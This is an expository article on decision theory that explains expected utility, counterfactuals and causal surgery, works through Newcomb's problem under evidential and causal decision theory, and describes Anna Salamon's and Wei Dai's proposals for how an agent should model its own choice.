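# Updateless decision theory and the dispute over counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem

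## Expected utility, conditionals and causal graphs

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, ought to choose when it does not know what will come of its choice. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should weigh the value of each possible result by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use when the agent's own act is evidence about the world, and their main test case is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, in which an agent decides how to respond to each possible observation using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. In the same month, Anna Salamon argued that the older dispute depends on what people mean by sentences of the form "if you did this, that would happen". Both proposals draw on a few ideas about probability,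 conditionals and causation.

### Expected utility

To set up a decision, a theorist lists the acts open to the agent, the states of the world that the agent cannot control, and the outcome of each act in each state. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The probability of a state is usually taken to be the agent's degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

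The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella to carry is worth 10.

- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

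She should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, she would rank them the same way, but taking the umbrella would now score 4 and leaving it 4.4. Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who has many. Payoffs in decision theory puzzles are still usually given in dollars, with each dollar counted as one unit of utility to keep the arithmetic simple.

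The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the probability of rain is the same for both acts. Studying for an exam, however, makes passing more likely. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* ignores this when he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. To calculate expected utility, he needs the probability of passing if he studies and the probability of passing if he does not, and "if" has more than one meaning in those phrases.

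### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it down

A barometer illustrates the difference. A drop in air pressure makes the needle fall and often causes a storm soon afterwards, but neither the needle's fall nor the storm causes the other. In an invented sample of 1,000 days, pressure is low on 200, and storms follow on 160 of those 200 days and on 40 of the other 800. The barometer is imperfect, so its needle falls on only 180 of the low-pressure days and also on 40 of the others. Storms follow on 144 of those 180 days and on 2 of those 40.

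The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The needle is low on 220 days and a storm follows on 146 of them, so the probability of a storm given a low needle is 146/220, or about 0.66. The probability of a storm across all days is only 0.2, so anyone who sees a low needle has good reason to bring in the washing.

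Now suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle down. This doesn't change the air outside, so the chance of a storm is still 0.2. "The probability of a storm if the needle is low" may therefore mean 0.66 or 0.2, depending on whether the speaker has in mind learning that the needle is low or making it low.

Once the pressure is known, the needle's position doesn't change the probability of a storm. On low-pressure days the storm rate is 0.8 whether the needle has fallen (144 of 180) or stuck (16 of 20), and on other days it is 0.05 either way. In Hans Reichenbach's terminology, the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Probabilistic Causation*, 1997).

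Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, argues that conditional probability is the wrong reading of "if" for making decisions. An agent who relied on it would tamper with barometers to prevent storms and avoid the doctor because people who visit doctors are more often ill. The barometer case is a weaker objection than it looks, because a careful agent would condition on everything it knows. It knows that it moved the needle itself, and a needle moved by hand is no evidence about the weather. The problem remains when an act is evidence of a condition it does not cause and the agent knows nothing else that would cancel that evidence.

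English grammar marks roughly the same distinction. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. The first sentence is about what to conclude about the actual world on learning that Oswald wasn't the killer, while the second is about what would have happened if he hadn't killed Kennedy. Philosophers call sentences of the second kind counterfactuals.

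### Closest worlds and backtracking

It is hard to say what makes a counterfactual true. The simplest "if" in logic is useless here because it makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, quotes Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. Under this rule, it is true that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F, and also true that it would not have.

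Goodman also saw that a counterfactual relies on unstated facts. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. The speaker cannot hold every other actual fact constant, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. She must hold constant the facts that would still have been true had she struck it, and she needs further counterfactuals to identify them.

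Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 offered an account of counterfactuals that many philosophers still accept in some form. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the worlds closest to the actual one among those where A holds. To work out what would have happened if this glass had dropped, we consider worlds much like ours except that the glass drops, and ignore worlds where bubble wrap suddenly appears around it. The account also explains why adding a condition can make a true conditional false. The match lights in the closest worlds where I strike it, but not in the closest worlds where I strike it in a room without oxygen, which are further from the actual one.

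Lewis first took "closest" to mean most similar overall. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, yet a world in which the button short-circuits and life goes on is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of priorities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out. The first priority is to avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature, the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the nearest world where Nixon presses the button shares our past until shortly before the press, when a small violation of the laws (a "small miracle") makes him press it, and nuclear war follows.

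The ranking counts against what Lewis called backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed event to a different past that would have led to it. Suppose Tom wears his heavy coat only when the morning forecast is bad. Today the forecast was good, the day is warm, and he left the coat at home.

- "If Tom had worn his coat today, he would be too hot." The speaker keeps the forecast and the weather as they were and changes only the coat. This is the non-backtracking reading.
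- "If Tom had worn his coat today, the forecast would have been bad." Here the speaker reasons back from the coat to Tom's grounds for wearing it. This is the backtracking reading.

Both sentences are natural English, and they conflict, because on the second Tom might be quite comfortable. A listener can usually tell from context which one the speaker intends, but when the listener can't, an argument can go wrong.

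Lewis's ranking has counterexamples too. You decline to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend says you would have won if you had bet. The remark sounds right, but it assumes the coin would still have landed heads, even though the toss came after the imagined history diverged from the real one. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

### Causal graphs and surgery

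Causal graphs give a way to calculate counterfactuals without judging how similar two worlds are. Each variable is a quantity or event that can take different values, and an arrow runs from a variable to any other variable it directly affects. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. The modeller specifies how each variable's value, or the probability of each value, depends on its parents.

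The weather example has three variables and two arrows, one from pressure to needle and one from pressure to storm. The probability of low pressure is 0.2. The needle falls with probability 0.9 when pressure is low and 0.05 when it is not. A storm comes with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.05 when it is not. To find out what would happen if someone pushed the needle down, the modeller performs what Pearl and his followers call surgery:

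1. Start from the graph with all its probabilities.
2. Set the needle to "low", erase the arrow that runs into it from pressure, and leave every other arrow and probability alone.
3. Compute the rest. Pressure has no parents and keeps its probability of 0.2, so the probability of a storm is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2.

Pearl writes do(X = x) for step 2. Someone who merely sees a low needle erases nothing. The observation is evidence about pressure, so the probability that pressure is low rises from 0.2 to 180/220, about 0.82, and the chance of a storm rises with it.

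| | Probability of low pressure | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks at the needle | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| You see that the needle is low | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| You push the needle down | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| You lower the pressure itself | 1.00 | 0.80 |

As the last row shows, surgery on a cause carries through to its effects. It blocks only the inference from an effect back to its causes, so counterfactuals computed this way do not backtrack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill with its knob on high. If the flame were low, the meat would be rare, but the knob would still be on high. The method also handles the coin. No arrow runs from your bet to the toss, so the toss comes up heads whether you bet or not.

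Pearl claims that three decades of work on such models has settled which probability a decision-maker should use. He adds that people could hardly agree on causal statements as well as they do if they relied on similarity, which may differ from person to person. The question is less settled than he claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an open dispute over whether anyone can explain what the equations in a causal model mean without using counterfactuals, which would be Goodman's circle again. It is also unclear how to treat suppositions more complicated than setting a few variables. Salamon concedes that surgery begins from a list of variables to set, and that the method does not cover how to turn an English "if" into such a list. When the supposition is about an agent's own choice, the list might contain the bodily movement or something further back that produces it.

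### Why a deterministic agent needs an account of "would"

A comment under *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* defines an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs for a given input and then picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. A chess program is an agent under this definition, but a planet is not, because it doesn't compare alternatives. A deterministic chess program may examine thirty legal moves, but its code and the board position determine which one it outputs. So when it calculates the result of a queen sacrifice that it won't choose, it is evaluating an event that cannot happen.

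The program still has to give that move a sensible score, because it chooses its move by comparing scores. If every conditional with a false first half is true, the program runs into the problem in Goodman's butter example, and the sacrifice "would" both win at once and lose at once. Conditional probability has a related problem. An agent certain that it will not perform an act gives that act probability zero, so calculating P(outcome | act) requires dividing by zero.

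An agent does not know what it will do until it has finished deliberating, so from its own point of view no option is contrary to fact. This keeps the probability of each option above zero, so the conditional probabilities are defined, but it does not settle what to infer from each option. When the agent supposes an act, it must either revise its beliefs about whatever usually leads to that act, as someone does who sees a barometer needle fall, or leave them alone, as someone does who pushes the needle down. Any agent that can evaluate its options has some rule for this built in, whether or not its designer thought about it. In chess, the rule does not affect a move's score, because the position on the board is the same whatever led the program to choose the move.

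### Acts and policies

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes an observation. The agent updates on an observation E by replacing each P(A) with P(A | E). It can wait for the observation, update, and then pick the act with the highest expected utility under its new probabilities. Or, before the observation, it can use its prior to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make.

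Suppose the walker now has the barometer, and the risk is a storm instead of rain. If she waits and sees a low needle, the chance of a storm is 0.66, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 3.4 and taking it is worth 5. If she sees a high needle, the chance is 54/780, or 0.07, and leaving it is worth about 9.3. She therefore takes the umbrella when the needle is low and leaves it when the needle is high. If she chooses before looking, she has four policies to compare. Always taking the umbrella is worth 5, and never taking it is worth 8. Taking it only when the needle is low is worth 0.22 × 5 + 0.78 × 9.3, or about 8.4, and taking it only when the needle is high is worth about 4.6. The best policy is to take it only when the needle is low, which is also what she would do if she waited.

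The two methods agree because the value of a policy here is a sum with one term for each observation, and she can maximize each term without changing the other. What she would do if she saw a high needle does not affect how often the needle is low or what happens to her when it is.

That independence fails when somebody responds to the policy itself. Suppose a museum owns a painting worth 100 and thieves always ask for a ransom of 60. Thieves learn which museums pay, so a museum that pays has a 0.5 chance of a theft and one that refuses has a 0.1 chance. A director who chooses only after a theft will pay, because paying leaves the museum with 40 and refusing leaves it with nothing. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.

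A director who adopts the better policy and then suffers a theft has to do something that looks plainly worse given what she now knows. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, following a plan in this way means that the later self simply carries it out, rather than deciding on the information and goals it has at the time. If the director can bind herself in advance, by a contract or a public pledge with penalties, she should do so even under ordinary expected utility theory. Decision theorists disagree about whether she has reason to refuse when she never bound herself and the painting is already gone.

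## How Newcomb's problem separates causal and evidential reasoning

The thieves in the museum example respond to a policy they have had time to learn about. In Newcomb's problem, a being forecasts one choice by one person and fixes the payoffs before the person chooses. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In the article, he said he was not satisfied with his attempts to work through it.

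### The boxes and the forecast

One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the second box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you chose, a being called the Predictor forecast what you would do. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the second box, and if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. You know all of this, and as far as you know the Predictor has never been wrong. In a note, Nozick closed a loophole by specifying that the Predictor also leaves the second box empty if it expects you to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin.

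| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick made both boxes opaque (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). Later writers usually make the $1,000 box transparent and call the other "the opaque box". The change doesn't affect the problem, because the agent knows the $1,000 is there either way.

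*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists several further conditions that often go unstated. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. It fills the boxes before the agent's final deliberation begins, and the agent then has plenty of time to think. If the agent did its thinking earlier, that thinking might influence the forecast, and the choice could then affect what is in the boxes. The agent cares only about the money it gets from this one round, so it has no reason to protect its reputation.

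Neal also requires that nothing the agent knows about itself should change its estimate of how likely the Predictor is to be right, given either choice. The estimate should stay the same even if the agent knows that it hated its decision theory course or feels an initial pull towards one box. This means the agent can't be like the person who pushes the barometer needle down, with private knowledge that makes the choice uninformative about the forecast. The choice therefore remains evidence about the contents of the opaque box up to the moment the agent makes it.

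### The evidential calculation

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in 1965. Writing V(A) for the value of an act A and v(O) for the value of an outcome O:

V(A) = sum over all outcomes O of P(O | A) × v(O)

V(A) measures how glad the agent would be to learn that it was going to do A. Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

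- V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An agent following EDT takes one box. The Predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good for the result to hold. If it is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth r × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000, which simplifies to (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

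r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

(2r − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000

r > 0.5005

An evidential reasoner is indifferent between the two options if the Predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and prefers one-boxing if it is more accurate than that. At 51%, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. The threshold is low because the visible prize is small compared with the hidden one. If the visible box held $500,000, the Predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for the evidential reasoner to prefer one-boxing.

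Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gives a test that does not assume the Predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT recommends one-boxing if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The Predictor's overall accuracy does not determine whether this condition holds. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, but it never puts a million in any box, so an agent following EDT would take both boxes and collect $1,000.

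### The dominance argument

Another argument, which uses no probabilities, favors taking both boxes. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Either way, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so the agent should take both. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is better in every possible state of the world.

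The principle that a rational agent never chooses a dominated option is false as it stands. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, show this with a moviegoer who parks her car near an extortionist. He credibly threatens to smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether she comes back to a broken windshield or an intact one, she is better off not having paid, so refusing dominates paying. Yet she should obviously pay, since a new windshield costs $1,000. Dominance reasoning fails here, as it did for the student who decided not to study, because in both cases the act influences which state comes about.

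Two-boxers therefore use a narrower principle, which applies only to states that the agent knows it cannot causally influence. Spencer and Wells set out the argument this way:

1. If one option is better than another in every state, and the agent knows that it has no causal influence over those states, it is irrational to choose the worse option.
2. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the agent knows that its choice has no causal influence over which it is.
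3. So the agent should take both boxes.

The second premise follows from the problem's setup if causes never come after their effects, and Nozick set backward causation aside. One-boxers have to reject the first premise.

Someone might try to avoid the argument by describing the states differently. Nozick considered a table whose columns are "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong".

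| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates if the states are defined by whether the Predictor's forecast is right. With a 90% chance that it is right whatever the agent does, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, as in the evidential calculation. But a two-boxer can reasonably object that once the Predictor has made its forecast, the agent's choice determines whether the forecast is right, so these states are not beyond the agent's influence. Because this objection relies on causal influence, a payoff table alone cannot show that two-boxing is rational. The agent must also know which features of the situation its choice can affect.

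Even the narrower principle has critics among two-boxers. Spencer and Wells describe a being called the Frustrater that lets an agent take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take box A, the $100 is in B. If it predicted box B, the $100 is in A. If it predicted the envelope, each box holds $50. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the expected value of at least one box is $50 or more, so an agent that considers only causal effects will never take the envelope. But if the Frustrater is reliable, an agent that takes a box will get nothing, and Spencer and Wells think it is irrational to pass up the $40. They argue that cases like this can be turned into counterexamples to premise 1.

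They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and defend the choice using what they call an option's actual value, the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. An agent facing the Predictor can work out that two-boxing has the higher actual value without knowing what is in the opaque box, whereas an agent facing the Frustrater can't tell which box has the money. This seems a better argument than dominance, but it too relies on a particular view of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

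### Expected utility from counterfactuals

Nozick was puzzled that two respectable principles, dominance and expected utility, gave conflicting advice. Robert Stalnaker, who had published his closest-worlds account of conditionals in 1968, suggested a way to reconcile them in a letter of May 21, 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He thought the dominating act was plainly the rational one, and suggested that the mistake was using conditional probability to calculate expected utility. He replaced P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would be the case". An act can be evidence for a good state without helping to bring it about, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to perform the act.

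Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in an article of 1978 and separated two quantities that earlier theorists had run together. They called the evidential quantity V, or value, which measures how welcome the news of an act is. They called the other U, or utility, which measures how effective the act is in getting what the agent wants:

U(A) = sum over all outcomes O of P(if I did A, O would result) × v(O)

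Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest U. The "would" in the formula has to be read without backtracking. That reading holds the past fixed, including the forecast. If the opaque box is in fact full, it would still have been full had the agent chosen differently, and if it is empty it would still have been empty. (Salamon locates the whole dispute in this reading of "would".)

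Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Since the agent's choice has no effect on the contents, p is the same in both calculations:

- U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000
- U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

U(two-boxing) is exactly $1,000 higher than U(one-boxing) for every value of p, however accurate the Predictor is. If the Predictor is certain to be right, V is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Some one-boxers say that the choice in this case is simply between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the causal reply that someone who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

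The value of p depends on what the agent expects to do. If the Predictor is 90% accurate and the agent thinks it will one-box with probability q, then p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

| How likely the agent thinks it is to one-box | Probability that the box is full | U(one-boxing) | U(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to one-box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Undecided (0.5) | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
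| Certain to two-box | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An agent that has decided to two-box can expect $101,000 under both CDT and EDT. The theories differ on what the same agent would have got by taking one box, which is $900,000 under EDT and $100,000 under CDT.

Stalnaker accepted the consequence. He wrote that after taking both boxes, you should bet that you won't find the million, and that if you had taken only one, you should have bet that you would. He saw no reason for regret, because choosing differently would have changed the fair betting odds but not the contents of the box.

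Some defenders of CDT do not want to rely on probabilities of counterfactuals. If a coin stays in my pocket, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads had I tossed it. "It would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" might then both fail to be true, and the probabilities in the formula might not add up to one. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that counterfactuals sometimes fail to track the causal relations that Gibbard and Harper wanted them to.

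Lewis avoided the coin problem in 1981 by building causation into the states. A dependency hypothesis, which he labelled K, is a complete account of how everything the agent cares about does and does not depend causally on what it does now. The expected utility of an act is then

U(A) = sum over all hypotheses K of P(K) × v(K and A)

In Newcomb's problem two such hypotheses matter. On one, the million is in the box, so taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. On the other, the box is empty, so taking one box would yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000. The agent weights the two hypotheses by their probabilities, p and 1 − p, and gets the same answer as before. Neal quotes Lewis, who insists on using the unconditional probability of each hypothesis. If the agent replaced P(K) with P(K | A), the formula would give $900,000 for taking one box and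 $101,000 for taking both, and CDT would reduce to EDT.

A few philosophers dispute which theory supports which choice. Ellery Eells argued that EDT leads to two-boxing, and Wolfgang Spohn argued that CDT leads to one-boxing. Spencer and Wells consider both views unorthodox. The formulas alone can't settle which choice is right, since most one-boxers reject the causal formula and most two-boxers reject the evidential one.

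### Why two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers often appeal to results. Suppose 1,000 people take one box, another 1,000 take both, and the Predictor is right about 90% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 900 people get $1,000,000 each | 100 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 100 people get nothing | 900 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

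One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question that gave Lewis his title, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers can't blame bad luck for ending up poorer, because everyone could foresee it.

Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that he never had a choice about whether to have the million. The box was already empty when he chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Gibbard and Harper had similarly concluded that if someone who is good at predicting behaviour rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will end up rich. Lewis preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" them, because the payment comes before the choice and the choice does not cause it.

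Lewis then concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral. They would have to accept it only if a Predictor could also pre-reward choices that are irrational by EDT's standard, without taking anyone by surprise. Lewis imagined a Predictor that tries to do this by announcing that it will put in the million if and only if it forecasts whichever choice EDT rates as worse. The agent believes the announcement.

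- Suppose EDT rates one-boxing as worse. Then the Predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, so one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, and EDT rates it as better.
- Suppose EDT rates two-boxing as worse. Then two-boxing is strong evidence of a million, and EDT rates it as better.
- Suppose EDT rates them equally. Then nobody gets a million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

Each supposition contradicts itself, so no such Predictor is possible. An announcement that a choice will bring riches is evidence in favour of that choice, and an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it into account.

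Some of Lewis's listeners thought the first supposition might be consistent. They imagined an agent who reasons that he will certainly do the rational thing, that there is therefore almost certainly no million for him, and that he should take both boxes to get the thousand. Lewis answered that an agent who is already certain of his choice has stopped deliberating. Such an agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so EDT can no longer compare his options.

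Lewis concluded that the argument ends in a standoff. A follower of EDT who expects to do worse by making a choice already has decisive reason to avoid it, so one-boxers can consistently treat predictable poverty as a sign of a mistake. Two-boxers can consistently deny that it proves anything. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales also argues that the taunt fails to settle the dispute, and he counts Terry Horgan as another philosopher who thinks so. Horgan defended one-boxing, so two-boxers are not the only ones who see a standoff.

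In other words, the one-boxer and the two-boxer disagree about which people to compare. The one-boxer uses the bottom row of the table, which groups people by what they chose. The two-boxer compares people within each of the upper rows, where everyone faced the same contents. Two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead in both of those rows, but $799,000 behind on average. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because most one-boxers faced a full box and most two-boxers faced an empty one.

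Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica thinks that long-run riches are evidence of rationality, provided that the person faces the same choice repeatedly and always chooses the same way. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. Each relies on an assumption the other rejects. Erica must treat the contents of the box as part of how well a way of choosing performs, even though no individual choice puts anything in the box, while Chloe must treat them as part of the agent's starting position, even though they almost always match what the agent goes on to do. In Gallow's later version of the dialogue, Chloe arrives at a new causal theory, on which the mark of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run, not the wealth they have.

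The Predictor pays people according to how they will decide, so anyone who can reliably be expected to follow CDT can expect an empty box. Chloe's complaint would be easy to accept if the payment depended on something unrelated to the decision, such as height, because short people aren't irrational for missing out on a lottery that favors tall people. *Newcomb University* makes fun of CDT followers' predictable losses with a dialogue in which an expert on avoiding electric shocks keeps putting his fingers into special outlets that shock only shock-avoidance experts, and leave children, animals and freshmen unharmed. The dialogue makes the causal position look absurd, but it doesn't identify a false step in the expert's reasoning. A causal theorist would want to know whether the expert would have avoided the shock by pulling his hand away on a given occasion, or would only have learned that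 no shock was coming.

Causal decision theorists can partly answer the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which a rational person who expects to meet the Predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the forecast. Doing so causes the Predictor to fill the box, so it is rational under CDT. On this view, one-boxing later is still irrational, and someone who arrives unprepared should take both boxes. The museum director who could bind herself before a theft was in much the same position.

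### How philosophers answer

Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they divided almost evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half were being silly. The *Scientific American* readers who wrote in after Martin Gardner discussed the problem there were less evenly split. Of the 652 who sent in answers in 1974, 483 (about 74%) would take one box, though they were not a random sample of the public.

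Professional philosophers lean the other way, according to the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", and respondents could accept or lean towards either answer, or endorse more than one. The exclusive figures leave out respondents who endorsed more than one.

| Answer | All who endorsed it | Endorsed only this answer |
|---|---|---|
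| One box | 31.19% | 30.72% |
| Two boxes | 39.03% | 38.47% |
| Other | 30.81% | not given |

The percentages are shares of 1,071 respondents, so about 334 favoured one box and 418 favoured two. "Other" combines several attitudes, so a philosopher who thinks the problem is badly posed is counted with one who is undecided. For the same survey's question about free will, PhilPapers lists these attitudes separately: a combination of views, an alternative view, a question too unclear to answer, no fact of the matter, undecided, and a residual "other".

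Another 714 people, 40% of the 1,785 who took part, skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. That was more than for any of the survey's other main questions. Among the philosophers who picked a side, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by about five to four.

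## Two readings of "if Joe took one box"

People can agree on all the payoffs in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about which boxes to take. In forum posts from 2009, Anna Salamon traced the disagreement to sentences like "if Joe took one box, he would make more money". She argued that such sentences have at least two readings, one favouring one-boxing and another favouring two-boxing.

In her version, Joe walks into a square. A being flies past his head with a brain scanner, drops the two boxes and leaves, and a trustworthy passer-by explains the rules. Joe wants as much money as he can get. The argument has five steps.

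1. To ask what Joe should do is to ask how much he would make if he took one box, and how much if he took both.
2. Joe is a deterministic physical system. His present state, together with whatever can reach him before he acts, settles what he will do. There is no moment at which this Joe, with exactly his actual past, could go either way.
3. Suppose he is about to take both boxes. "Joe takes one box" then describes something that isn't going to happen. To say what he would earn, we have to imagine altering the world so that it does happen, and then watch how much money he gets.
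4. Different alterations produce a one-boxing Joe, and he earns different amounts in them.
5. So nobody can say what Joe should do without first choosing an alteration.

Salamon considers two ways to alter the situation so that Joe takes one box. We could change only what he takes, after the Predictor has left, which leaves the forecast as it was. Or we could change both what he takes and the forecast, which she treats as equivalent to changing Joe's brain before the scan. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, Joe could expect $100,000 from one box under the first alteration and $900,000 under the second. These are the two figures on which CDT and EDT disagreed. Taking both boxes is worth $101,000 either way, because Joe is going to do that anyway, so there is nothing to alter.

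The description involving the brain is the better of her two descriptions of the second alteration because it explains why Joe's act and the forecast match. A change to his brain before the scan affects both, so the match follows from how the scanner works. Someone who edits the act and the forecast separately could just as well pair one-boxing with a forecast of two-boxing.

Joe could also leave with one box because the ground swallowed the other or because his hand went into spasm. We ignore these cases because they change what happens to Joe without changing what he decides. A one-boxer might object that the act-only alteration is no better than the spasm. But a causal theorist can place the change inside Joe's deliberation, after the scan, so that he does decide on one box and the forecast is wrong.

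The argument doesn't depend on strict determinism either. If chance events in Joe's brain left him 90% likely to two-box, a scanner could still detect that tendency, and we could still make the alteration before or after the scan.

### The action, the innards and the algorithm

Salamon also asked how someone should design an agent that chooses by comparing its options, as a chess program does. The program would still run if the designer assigned payoffs to the options at random, but the designer needs a rule for calculating payoffs that makes the program do well.

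*Decision theory*, the third of her posts, uses causal graphs for this. The agent sets one variable by surgery to each of its possible values, computes what follows, and picks the value with the best outcome. The post gives three candidates for the variable.

The agent could set its **action**. This surgery cuts the arrows into the action, so the agent has to treat the forecast as independent of what it does, and it takes both boxes. Salamon identifies this design with causal decision theory, "if causal decision theory is what I think it is".

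The agent could set its **innards**, meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its movements. Arrows run from the innards to the action and to the forecast, because the being scanned the innards. The agent takes one box because it reasons that if it had the innards of a one-boxer, the being would have scanned them and put the million in the box.

An agent could also set the **output of the algorithm** it runs. The same algorithm may run in several places, such as the agent's head and a simulation that the Predictor uses. Setting the output changes what happens in all of those places, so this agent also takes one box.

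The second and third designs can choose differently when nobody scans anyone. Salamon's example is a prisoner's dilemma against Clippy, an imaginary machine whose only goal is more paperclips. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that sets its innards will defect, because its circuitry has no physical effect on Clippy and it gets more by defecting whatever Clippy does. An agent that sets its algorithm's output also considers the chance that Clippy runs the same algorithm. If that chance is s, and Clippy otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates when s is above one third.

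| Variable the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Clippy, with no scan |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Two boxes | Defect |
| Innards | One box | Defect |
| Algorithm's output | One box | Cooperate if Clippy is likely enough to run the same algorithm |

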